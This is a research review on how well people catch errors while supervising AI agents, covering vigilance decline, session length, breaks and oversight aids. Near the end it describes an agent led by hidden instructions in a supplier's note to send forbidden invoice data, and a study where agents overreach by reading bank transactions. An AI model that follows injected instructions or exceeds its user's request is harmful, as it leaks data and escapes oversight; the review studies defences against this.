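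Agents work slowly by laboratory standards. In Guo and colleagues' recordings, the agent took about seven steps in 93 seconds on tasks the researchers set, and six steps in 72 seconds on tasks people chose themselves. This is around five steps a minute, close to the six assumed for the grocery order. A slow pace should make detection easier, although uneven timing should reduce that benefit.

Knowing the agent's goal probably helps users most when the agent departs far from it. A user who expects the agent to open the shopping cart will notice if it opens a loyalty program instead. But if the agent sets the milk quantity to twelve during a step the user expected, knowing the goal helps only if the user reads the number.

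People should try harder when they bear the loss themselves, but participants in the supervision studies had little to lose. Having something to lose also may not direct their attention to the right place, since target frequency influenced searchers more than reward did when the two conflicted.

Being free to look away could help or hurt people's ability to catch an agent's errors. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of AI described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Both would have missed any error that was visible only while they were looking away. But someone who looks up just for the payment page spends very little time watching and may be fairly alert when it appears.

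Agents also fix many of their own errors, which makes it harder to decide what a watcher should catch. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded agent runs, which included web browsing and work on documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. In 553 of those 725 cases, the point at which the agent recognized the problem was visible in the record.

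If a watcher had stopped the agent at every error, about half of the interruptions would have been unnecessary. People who learn this from experience have a good reason to wait and see whether the agent fixes an error itself. Waiting is safer when the agent is filling a shopping cart than when it is sending an email. Waiting also makes a watcher's silence hard for researchers to interpret, because someone who says nothing may have noticed the error and expected the agent to fix it.

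### Supervising a recording of Operator

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closest to testing a watch mode. They studied dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. They built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern.

The 22 participants joined by video call for about an hour. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others, in a balanced order, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. They watched the agent in a recording rather than live, beside a text version of its plan, and could pause the video. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

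Across the 16 dark patterns, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised an AI agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows a higher avoidance rate in 10. The rate was the same in four tasks and lower in two, so the claim of 14 is correct only if ties count as improvements.

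Each rate comes from only 10 to 12 people. One of the two declines, from 100% to 91%, reflects a difference of one person. The other, from 40% to 25%, occurred on a site that misled people into thinking they had to register.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from people watching. In an earlier part of the study, Operator worked on the same sites by itself. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five:

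| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| *Average of the other 11 patterns* | *90%* | *98%* |

If the recordings resembled those earlier runs, the watcher usually had nothing to catch in the other 11 tasks. Supervisors scored 98% on those tasks largely because the agent had already done the right thing. The five patterns in the table are a harder test, and supervisors avoided them 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. But this comparison also mixes the person's judgment with the agent's. Researchers would have to compare Operator with and without a watcher to measure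 what watching adds.

Supervisors also avoided some manipulations without recognizing them. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. In signal detection terms, they had a lenient criterion, and they faced no penalty for ending a task. Every site contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often they would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Nobody can calculate their sensitivity without that false-alarm rate.

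Watching seems to have narrowed what people looked at. When asked whether they had noticed manipulation, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after supervising an agent, compared with 59% after doing tasks alone. This small gap may be explained by what participants said in interviews. Four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling.

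A watcher with tunneled attention may be awake and looking at the screen, so checking that they are present would not reveal the problem. They would probably notice the quantity of milk if the agent had just changed it, but would be less likely to notice that the shop had added a second product to the cart or that a cheaper carton was listed beside the one the agent chose. The agent's movements could cause tunneling in the first minute as easily as in the thirtieth, so tunneling lowers detection from the start and does not explain a decline over time.

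The split screen added to people's mental load. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, which took time away from checking the page. One of them assumed that it had picked the cheapest product.

The study can't show whether any of this got worse with time. Participants had an hour for 16 tasks, or less than four minutes each, including a questionnaire and an interview. They also switched tasks often and answered questions in between, so the session was very different from half an hour of uninterrupted watching.

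### Running a live agent beside other work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used a live agent in the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that shows the agent's browser live beside a written log. They ran three tasks at once so that the researchers could see how people supervise while multitasking. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

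| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures count failures of the person and the agent together. They don't measure how often people missed an error, because people sometimes noticed one and left it. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

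In six attempts, the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, a rough detection rate of one half, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

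The single mistake with the pizza order shows that an agent's text summary can mislead someone who relies on it. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the live browser view correctly showed only two.

Eight of the twelve participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else and then review its work, in large part because the system was slow. This preference fits the products that invite users to step away, but the researchers had set up the session to encourage multitasking, so it doesn't show what people do at home.

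The 20 participants in Guo and colleagues' study chose how to supervise, and their approaches differed greatly. One group frequently took over and handed control back. Another stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. A hands-off group let the agent do nearly everything, and the researchers excluded its sessions from a later analysis because they contained no interventions to predict.

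That group may have been inattentive, or the agent may have done what they wanted. The published analysis doesn't show which, because it records when people intervened but not which errors they let through. The other groups intervened about once for every seven steps without an intervention. People who act that often are sharing the work, which makes them poor subjects for a study of vigilance. The sessions were also short. Each task took about 85 to 117 seconds, including the human steps, so all 20 would take about 34 minutes.

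### Checking an agent's work afterwards

Much of the research on supervising agents examines how people review an agent's work after it has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set limits on an agent beforehand, planned with it, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

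Reviewing differs from watching because the evidence is still there after a lapse of attention, as it is with a mammogram. The bigger danger in a review is stopping too early. Low detection in a review is therefore weak evidence about detection during live watching, but it does show how hard the errors are to recognize when time pressure is low.

In their other two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to imagine returning to a finished task and to judge whether the agent's answer was right. Twelve people tried three designs for summarizing the agent's work. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

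For the third study, the team built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Another 12 people used it for four tasks and the ordinary log for four others. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

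People found errors faster, but accuracy differed by only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. They also became more confident about the errors they missed. They missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they knew their job was to find mistakes, had about five minutes, and could consult any website. They had not been watching for long, so a long watch doesn't explain these misses.

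Dissanayake and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that the supplied checks missed, and one with a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

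Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Rarity can't explain the low rate, because half of the solutions that initially passed the checks were wrong. But participants didn't know that and may have expected defects to be rare.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond what the experiment required. One defective program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but rerunning the supplied example or testing canceled charges might not have. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

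Most people who failed did not realize it. Of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking watchers whether they are still confident would therefore be a poor way to check whether they are still catching errors.

### Why success rose in the second round

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, whereas a simple vigilance decrement would have made the rate fall. Silent-defect tasks took about eight minutes on average. If the other tasks took about as long, the second round began after roughly 25 minutes of work, by which time most of the average decline Teichner found would already have occurred.

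The improvement doesn't rule out a vigilance decrement. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant had thought that all three were fine, learned that one had failed, and checked more thoroughly from then on. Participants had also had practice with the interface by the second round. No group did both rounds without feedback, so the benefits of feedback and practice could have outweighed any decline from time on task.

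People went beyond the required checks about as often in the second round (91% of cases) as in the first (92%), but the share of cases in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The feedback and practice seem to have made people better at choosing and interpreting checks rather than more willing to do them.

A visible failure had a less certain effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. A failure may make people suspicious until a single success reassures them, which would mean that complacency returns within minutes.

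The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each task, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Overall, people did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%). The effect appears only when the later cases are split into small groups, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

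### A test with one seeded error

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of which concerns either skills that fade with prolonged use of AI or approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve. Both could occur without vigilance decrement, which is a decline during a single session and could affect even people whose skills are intact.

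The missing experiment would have participants watch an agent shop for groceries for 40 minutes and stop it if it departed from their list. The researchers would plant one error, such as the twelve cartons of milk. One group would see it at minute 2, another at minute 10 and a third at minute 30. Everything else about the error, including how long it stayed on the screen, would be the same.

Each of the three errors needs a separate group of people, because anyone who caught the one at minute 2 would then expect more.

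With only one hit or miss from each person, the groups have to be large. If detection is *p₁* in one group and *p₂* in another, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

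| Detection at minute 2 | Detection at minute 30 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 138 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |
| 84.1% | 77.5% | 555 |

The experiment would need 414 people, 138 in each of three groups, which is more than ten times as many as Dissanayake and colleagues tested. If the researchers wanted to compare every pair of groups and corrected for the three comparisons, they would need about 185 people in each group.

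The last row of the table uses the exponential curve based on Teichner's averages, which predicts a fall of less than seven points between minute 2 and minute 30. An experiment designed to detect a 15-point drop would probably miss a drop that small.

Needless interruptions, or false alarms, matter as much as misses. They could be counted in the groups with late errors, since those groups would watch many minutes of correct work. Stopping the agent would need to carry a penalty, such as losing a small part of the participant's payment. Otherwise people could avoid missing errors by stopping the agent constantly, as Tang and colleagues' participants were free to do.

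An eye tracker would help explain the misses by distinguishing people who never looked at the error from those who looked at the "12" and did nothing. The second group may have failed to register it, forgotten the list, or expected the agent to correct itself, and the researchers could ask them about this right afterwards.

As in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, a decline could reflect growing trust instead of time on task. A fourth group could help separate these explanations. Its members would spend the first 28 minutes on something unrelated, then read a record of what the agent had done correctly and start watching. If they caught the error at minute 30 about as often as others caught it at minute 2, the long watch would be the more likely cause of the decline. If they missed it as often as people who had watched from the start, trust would be the better explanation, although reading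 about the agent's success may build less trust than seeing it.

Finding no difference would not rule out a small decline. If 138 people in each group all watched attentively and 80% caught the error at both minute 2 and minute 30, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points either way, small enough to rule out a 15-point fall but not the smaller one expected from Teichner's averages.

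## Do brief sessions escape the decline?

Detection should decline less in someone who watches an agent for five minutes than in someone who watches for an hour. The size of the difference depends on how soon the decline begins, and published estimates vary. McWilliams and Ward write that a short task may show no decrement. Guidetti and colleagues put the usual onset within 15 minutes, or as early as 8 minutes in very demanding work. In a few laboratory tasks, detection declines even sooner.

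### The shortest tasks that show a decline

In 1983, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang showed people blurred digits, one a second for eight minutes, and asked them to report every 0. Performance fell within five minutes, according to Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007) in *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*.

That task needed special projection equipment. *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress* (Temple and colleagues, 2000) used a 12-minute computer version in which people had to report each letter O that appeared among Ds and backwards Ds. The short task reproduced the decline, high workload and stress of tasks that last half an hour or more.

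Helton and colleagues gave the letter task to two small groups of students and scored them every two minutes:

| Minutes | Letters detected, first group (12 people) | Letters detected, second group (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| 3–4 | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| 5–6 | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| 7–8 | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| 9–10 | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| 11–12 | 88.4% | 91.6% |

Detection rates fell by eight percentage points in both groups. People in the first group missed, on average, about one of 23 letters in the first two minutes and nearly three of 23 in the last two.

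Each group lost only about 1.5 points between the first two minutes and the next two. The largest drop came in minutes 5 and 6 for one group and in minutes 7 and 8 for the other, so people who stopped after four minutes would have avoided most of the loss. But the groups were small, and scores that start near 100% can hide an early decline, because someone can become a little worse at seeing the letters and still catch nearly all of them.

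A harder task produced a measurable decline within a session of about four and a half minutes. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had students watch a small oval that appeared 50 times a minute. The students pressed the space bar when it was 25 millimeters from the center of the screen and did nothing when it was 20. Among the 92 students who worked without interruption, sensitivity (A′) fell from 0.908 in the first two blocks to 0.883 in the last, and correct responses slowed by 70 milliseconds. A′ can fall when people only become more reluctant to respond, so this experiment is better evidence of an early decline than of its cause.

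These short declines may also differ from those in long watches. In some studies of longer watches, blood flow in the brain slowed as detection fell. Helton and colleagues measured blood flow in one of their groups and blood oxygen in the other, and neither changed significantly over the 12 minutes. The groups were too small to rule out a slight change. If blood flow did hold steady, something else must cause at least the early part of the decline.

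### Whether a browser is as demanding

Each letter in Helton and colleagues' experiment appeared for 40 milliseconds, less time than a blink, in light gray behind a pattern of small circles. A watcher whose attention lapsed for two seconds would miss two letters completely, but could still catch a wrong quantity that stayed in the cart for ten seconds.

The letter task was also much faster than watching an agent. It showed 690 letters in 12 minutes, while an agent that takes six actions a minute would need almost two hours to take that many. If people tire with the number of judgments they make rather than with time, someone watching an agent could last far longer than the students did. We can't tell from the letter task whether this is so, because judgments and minutes increased together.

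Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, found that how clearly a signal stood out affected both how many signals people detected and how fast their performance declined. People's ability to spot a legible "12" on a white page should therefore hold up better over time than their ability to spot a faint gray letter, though the same may not be true of a substitute brand that looks almost like the right one.

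Some short tasks produced little or no decline. The number-monitoring experiment by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley was as long as the letter task and had the same share of signals, but its hit rate fell by about one point at most, compared with eight in the letter task. Judging numbers also resembles reading a web page more than spotting a masked letter does. Mammogram readers showed no decline over batches of 15 to 25 minutes, and people in Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues' collision task improved over the first nine minutes when targets were frequent.

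Signals were far more frequent in all of these than in agent sessions. The letter task had more than 11 a minute, whereas someone watching an agent may see none in an hour. When targets in the collision task were rare, people were clearly missing more of them after about five and a half minutes. Errors in a browser usually stay visible for longer, so the timing may not carry over, but the result is a reason not to assume that five-minute sessions are safe.

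A large decline within five minutes therefore seems unlikely when a watcher reads clear text at an agent's pace. It is more plausible when errors are visible only briefly, as when the agent sends an email two seconds after entering the wrong address.

### What a shorter session saves

An invented curve can show how much session length might matter. Suppose a watcher's hit rate after *t* minutes is

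p(t) = 0.70 + 0.15e^(−t/10)

The watcher starts at 85% and falls toward 70%, losing half of those 15 points in the first seven minutes. This is a faster and larger fall than Teichner's averages from laboratory watches, so it gives brief sessions a bigger advantage than they would probably have in practice. The average hit rate over a session of *T* minutes is

average = 0.70 + 0.15 × (10/T) × (1 − e^(−T/10))

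| Length of session | Average hit rate | Hit rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 minutes | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 15 minutes | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| 60 minutes | 72.5% | 70.0% |

After five minutes, the watcher's detection rate has fallen by about six of the 15 percentage points, so they miss about 21% of errors. Most of those misses aren't due to time on task, because the watcher was already missing 15% of errors in the first minute. Shortening the session doesn't reduce that initial 15%, and people looking for rare targets can start with a detection rate far below 85%.

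The average hit rate is the right figure only if errors are equally likely, and equally harmful, at every moment. Agents often do the harmless work first. In the grocery order, the agent spends most of the ten minutes searching, comparing and filling the cart, and the watcher can still correct any mistake made in those steps. The purchase comes last, when the hit rate on this curve is 75.5%, four points below the session's average. The gap between the final hit rate and the average is widest in sessions of about 18 minutes, where it reaches 4.5 points. It is smaller in an hour-long session because the hit rate has been close to its minimum for most of the hour.

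Even a four-point difference matters because the errors at the end are the ones that cost money or reach other people. An accurate report that someone catches 80% of an agent's errors could therefore overstate how many wrong purchases they would stop.

The curve may underestimate watchers' attention during purchases because it doesn't distinguish the payment page from other pages. A page with a total and a large "Place order" button could restore some attention, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's participants. An agent that stops to ask for approval gives the watcher an even clearer cue. The watcher gets no such cue when an agent sends an email without asking.

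On this curve, someone who ignored the first eight minutes of the grocery order and watched only the last two would be at 82% when the agent placed the order, instead of 75.5%. But however alert they were, they could not catch an error that was visible only on an earlier page, such as a wrong delivery date.

### How long agents take

In 2025, a small job could take an agent longer than the whole letter task lasted. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, on 37 computer tasks. They report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which would take a typical user less than 30 seconds. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to set up a user account with access to a single folder.

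Agent S2 spent between 75% and 94% of that time on calls to the AI model to plan the next step and check the last one, and very little of it clicking or typing. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent the model a growing history of its actions. Anyone watching would have seen the screen change less often as the task went on. They would have had more time to check each step, but also longer stretches with nothing new to look at.

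The account setup averaged little more than one step a minute. The agent in Guo and colleagues' 2026 study took about five steps a minute and finished its share of a typical task in around a minute and a half. Some sessions are therefore now short enough to avoid nearly all of the decline on the invented curve, although the comparison doesn't measure how much agents have sped up, because the tasks were different. At the other extreme, OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours.

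Those figures describe how long agents work, which is an upper limit on how long anyone watches them. A user who hands off a three-hour job and looks in four times, for two minutes each time, has watched for eight minutes. It would be more useful to know how long people keep the live view open and how much of that time they spend looking at it.

Faster agents would also help watchers less than one might expect from the shorter sessions. If an agent did the grocery order's 60 actions in two minutes instead of ten, time on task would hardly matter. But the watcher would see 30 actions a minute, a rate at which people in vigilance experiments detect fewer signals, and each error would stay on screen for about two seconds.

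### Whether a break restarts the clock

People may use an agent many times a day, so what happens between sessions matters as well. Suppose someone supervises an hour of agent work in twelve five-minute sessions, with a break after each. On the same invented curve, the result depends on how much of the lost detection each break restores:

| What each break restores | Average hit rate over the hour | Hit rate at the end of the last session |
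|---|---|---|
| All of the loss | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Half of the loss | 78.9% | 76.5% |
| None of it | 72.5% | 70.0% |

If breaks restore no vigilance, the watcher's vigilance declines over the twelve sessions as much as it would in one continuous watch. If each break restores half of the loss, the watcher still gets about two-thirds of the benefit of a full recovery.

Hemmerich and colleagues report that rest at least partly restores vigilance. The half-hour break in Mackworth's experiment restored it completely, but someone using an agent for one errand after another is more likely to pause for only a minute or two.

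Helton and Russell tested a pause of that length by interrupting the oval task for 1.76 minutes. One group rested while a countdown showed on the screen, another switched to the letter task, and a third carried on with the ovals.

| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest (90 people) | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms slower |
| Letter task (84 people) | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms slower |
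| Same task (92 people) | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms slower |

People who rested performed slightly better afterward than before, as measured by A′, although they still responded a little more slowly. In a second experiment, with 521 students and more kinds of interruption, performance was again best after rest and worst without interruption.

This is good evidence that a short rest helps, but we can learn little from it about recovery from a long watch. The students had worked for less than two minutes before the break in the first experiment and about three and a half in the second, so they had little to recover from. In the first experiment, the test after the break took only 53 seconds, which is too short to show whether the benefit lasted.

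Much shorter pauses may not be enough. In *Rapid vigilance and episodic memory decrements in COVID-19 survivors*, Zhao, Shibata and colleagues (2022) used an online version of the blurred-digit task with nine one-minute blocks and 15 seconds between them. Among 53 people who had recovered from COVID-19, accuracy was significantly lower by the fourth minute than in the first, and it declined more than in the comparison group of 83 people. At least in the recovered group, the decline built up across one-minute sessions despite the pauses. But the pauses offered little rest, since people spent them rating how tired and motivated they felt, and the infection may have made this group unusually quick to tire.

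Psychologists disagree about whether a break has to be restful. *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (Ariga and Lleras, 2011) proposes that the vigilance decrement occurs because people cannot keep the same goal active in their minds indefinitely. On this view, putting the goal aside for a moment and picking it up again should prevent the decline, even if the interruption is itself work.

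Ariga and Lleras asked people to remember some digits while they did a visual vigilance task. Performance declined steeply among people who had to recall the digits only at the end, but not in a group that had to respond to digits twice during the task. According to the University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011), the task took about an hour, and this second group was the only one of the four (84 participants in total) whose performance held steady. In another University of Illinois account, Lleras concluded that people should give themselves brief breaks during long tasks.

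This is hard to reconcile with the theory that watching uses up mental resources, because extra work should not replenish them. But Helton and Russell's results are hard to reconcile with Ariga and Lleras's explanation. Switching to the letter task also gave people a new goal for a while, yet their A′ fell as much as if they had never stopped. Helton and Russell, who favor the resource theory, argue that the letter task drew on some of the same mental resources as the oval task. The two experiments also covered very different lengths of time, so both results could be correct. An interruption might do little four minutes into an intense task but help a lot after half an hour of boredom.

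In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) compared two kinds of break in a half-hour task. Digits flashed on a screen, and people pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, 15 people watched a three-minute landscape film, 17 did a different attention test, and 13 continued the task without a break.

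Only the people without a break became significantly less accurate. Switching tasks had a statistically significant advantage over carrying on, but resting did not (p = 0.10). The groups were too small for this to show that switching is better than resting.

People's minds wandered more as the task went on, and neither kind of break stopped this. The breaks improved accuracy only when people said they were concentrating, which would be a serious limitation for someone watching an agent. However, unlike watching an agent, the digit task required a keypress almost every second.

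Together, these experiments suggest that a rest of two or three minutes between sessions probably restores some of the lost detection. None of them included more than a few real breaks, so they don't show that a user could watch short sessions all afternoon and be as alert in the last as in the first.

It is also harder to tell what counts as a rest with an agent than in a laboratory. Helton and Russell gave people a countdown because a break of unknown length can turn into another vigilance task, in which people watch for the break to end. A user who doesn't know when an agent will finish a slow step may be in the same position, with nothing to check but no safe way to stop watching. A progress bar with a reliable time estimate could turn some of that waiting into rest, but agents often can't predict how long a step will take.

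Rest is also unlikely to cure complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment suggested that people become less careful after a single correct result. If so, someone who comes back from lunch fully rested could still check the first order of the afternoon less closely than the first one that morning.

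## What keeps a watcher's detection up?

Rest does little to reduce a watcher's trust in a reliable agent. A product could reduce that trust by occasionally making the agent appear to go wrong.

### Planted errors

Airport X-ray software adds images of guns or knives to scans of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The planted images make weapons appear more often, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and they give screeners feedback that ordinary bags almost never provide. Similarly, a live view could show twelve cartons of milk in a cart that really holds two, and record whether the watcher pressed Stop.

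Vigilance experiments support giving watchers feedback. According to Al-Shargie and colleagues, people perform better when they are told about their hits and false alarms, and the benefit lasts into a later session without feedback. In the 18-minute experiment with periodic feedback, d′ fell less than half as far as without it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also fixed more silent defects after learning how their first solutions had done, although practice may have helped them too.

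Caruso and colleagues found, though, that when errors are very rare, constant feedback can make people even more reluctant to report them, so planted errors have to be fairly frequent. At the rate estimated from Operator's old error count, about 0.2% of the actions in a grocery order would be wrong. Planting one error in every sixty actions would raise that to 1.9%. A watcher with a d′ of 2.5 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and who uses the best strategy, would then catch 37% of errors instead of 11%. Needless interruptions would rise from fewer than one to about 14 per 100 tasks. These figures assume that the watcher takes planted errors as seriously as real ones.

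At that rate, a user would see almost eight planted errors for every real one and might dismiss a real error as another test. Airport screeners accept such tests as part of their job, but users may not, because they use an agent to save time. No published study seems to have tried planting errors in a live view to keep users alert.

### Returning control

In the cockpit experiments, people neglected gauges that a computer monitored steadily. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a remedy: they gave some people the monitoring job back for a while in the middle of the session, then returned it to the computer. Those people later caught more of the computer's failures than people who had never taken over. Doing the job themselves probably reminds people what a fault looks like and gets them used to checking again.

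In the grocery order, the user might choose the dairy products and let the agent do the rest. The user would then be doing some of the work they wanted to avoid. Taking over part of the task may also be less effective here than in a cockpit simulation, where faults came every few minutes. Someone who takes over from a reliable agent will usually find nothing wrong, which could increase their trust in it.

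Users would benefit more from taking over the steps where a mistake would do the most harm, such as entering the recipient's address on an email. The agent then can't get the address wrong, whether or not the user watches more closely afterwards.

### Slowing the agent down

People detect more signals when events come slowly, and several of Tang and colleagues' participants missed actions because the screen changed so fast. But slowing every action would waste the user's time. Five extra seconds on each of sixty actions would turn a ten-minute order into a fifteen-minute one. The longer watch would reduce detection only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.0% at the end, on the curve based on Teichner's averages.

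Delaying only a few important steps would add much less time. If the agent waited ten seconds between entering an email address and pressing Send, the watcher would have five times as long to read the address as with a two-second gap. Three such delays would add about half a minute to a session. The experiments on event rate make it plausible that this would improve detection, but they didn't test a pause before one important action.

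The watcher could also set the pace by pressing a key before each action. That would give them as much time as they needed, but it would turn watching into a series of approvals.

### Rewards and caffeine

Experiments on motivation and rewards have had mixed results, although paying people should help if they stop watching because something else seems more worthwhile. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, conclude that motivation has a modest effect and cannot reliably overcome limits on attention.

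Sharpe and colleagues suggest that biology may limit how long people can watch effectively, though they acknowledge that this remains an open question. The mammogram readers' cancer detection held steady through a batch, so any such limit must depend heavily on the task.

A reward for catching errors would also need a penalty for false alarms. Home users already have a reason to watch for errors, since they pay for the agent's mistaken purchases, so a small bonus from the product seems unlikely to add much motivation.

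Sharpe and colleagues report that caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the vigilance decrement, but not eliminate it. Neither would help a watcher who is alert but trusts the agent too much.

### Cues that show when to look

A monitor that flags suspicious actions could spare people from watching all the time. Each flag probably must point to a particular action, since Mackworth's general warning to expect more signals made no difference.

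In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for errors that no single step reveals. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient. The monitor tracks which data went into each file, so it can link the attachment to the forbidden rows.

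In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% with one agent, though blocking slightly impaired legitimate tasks.

The missed violations are a problem because a person who relies on the monitor may have stopped checking anything else. If the monitor flags a share *s* of errors, and the watcher catches a share *f* of the flagged errors and *u* of the others, overall detection is

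detection = s × f + (1 − s) × u

A monitor that misses too many errors can make a watcher worse at catching them. Suppose a watcher catches 50% of errors without a monitor. With one, they catch 76% of the errors it flags but only 20% of the rest, because they have mostly stopped looking. If the monitor flags 89% of errors, the watcher catches 70% overall. If it flags fewer than about 54%, they would do better without it. The 50% and 20% are invented for this example.

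Even if a monitor catches every error, people may not stop them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group had to approve or deny every action. For another group, an AI model approved eight actions in advance and left the participant to decide on the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones.

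People in the second group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in both groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it helpful. Without that action, the second group approved 40% and the first 32%, so the model's perfect selection still did not produce better decisions.

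### Checking that the user is present

Watch mode paused Operator on sensitive sites when the user left the page or became inactive. A check like this can prevent all misses during the time the software registers the user as absent, because the agent does nothing then. Suppose someone catches 70% of errors while watching but is away for 40% of the session. If errors are spread evenly, they catch 42% overall. A check that paused the agent whenever they were away would raise that to 70%.

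The check misses lapses of attention and attentional tunneling. It also doesn't help when a watcher sees a doubtful action and decides to let it pass. A check that relies on mouse or keyboard input measures only activity. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that activity alone doesn't show whether someone is really overseeing an agent, and neither does confidence alone or a correct final result alone.

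No published study seems to have tested whether presence checks improve detection. Tang and colleagues compare their setup to Operator's watch mode, but their recordings did not pause when someone became inactive, so they could not compare people with and without such a check.

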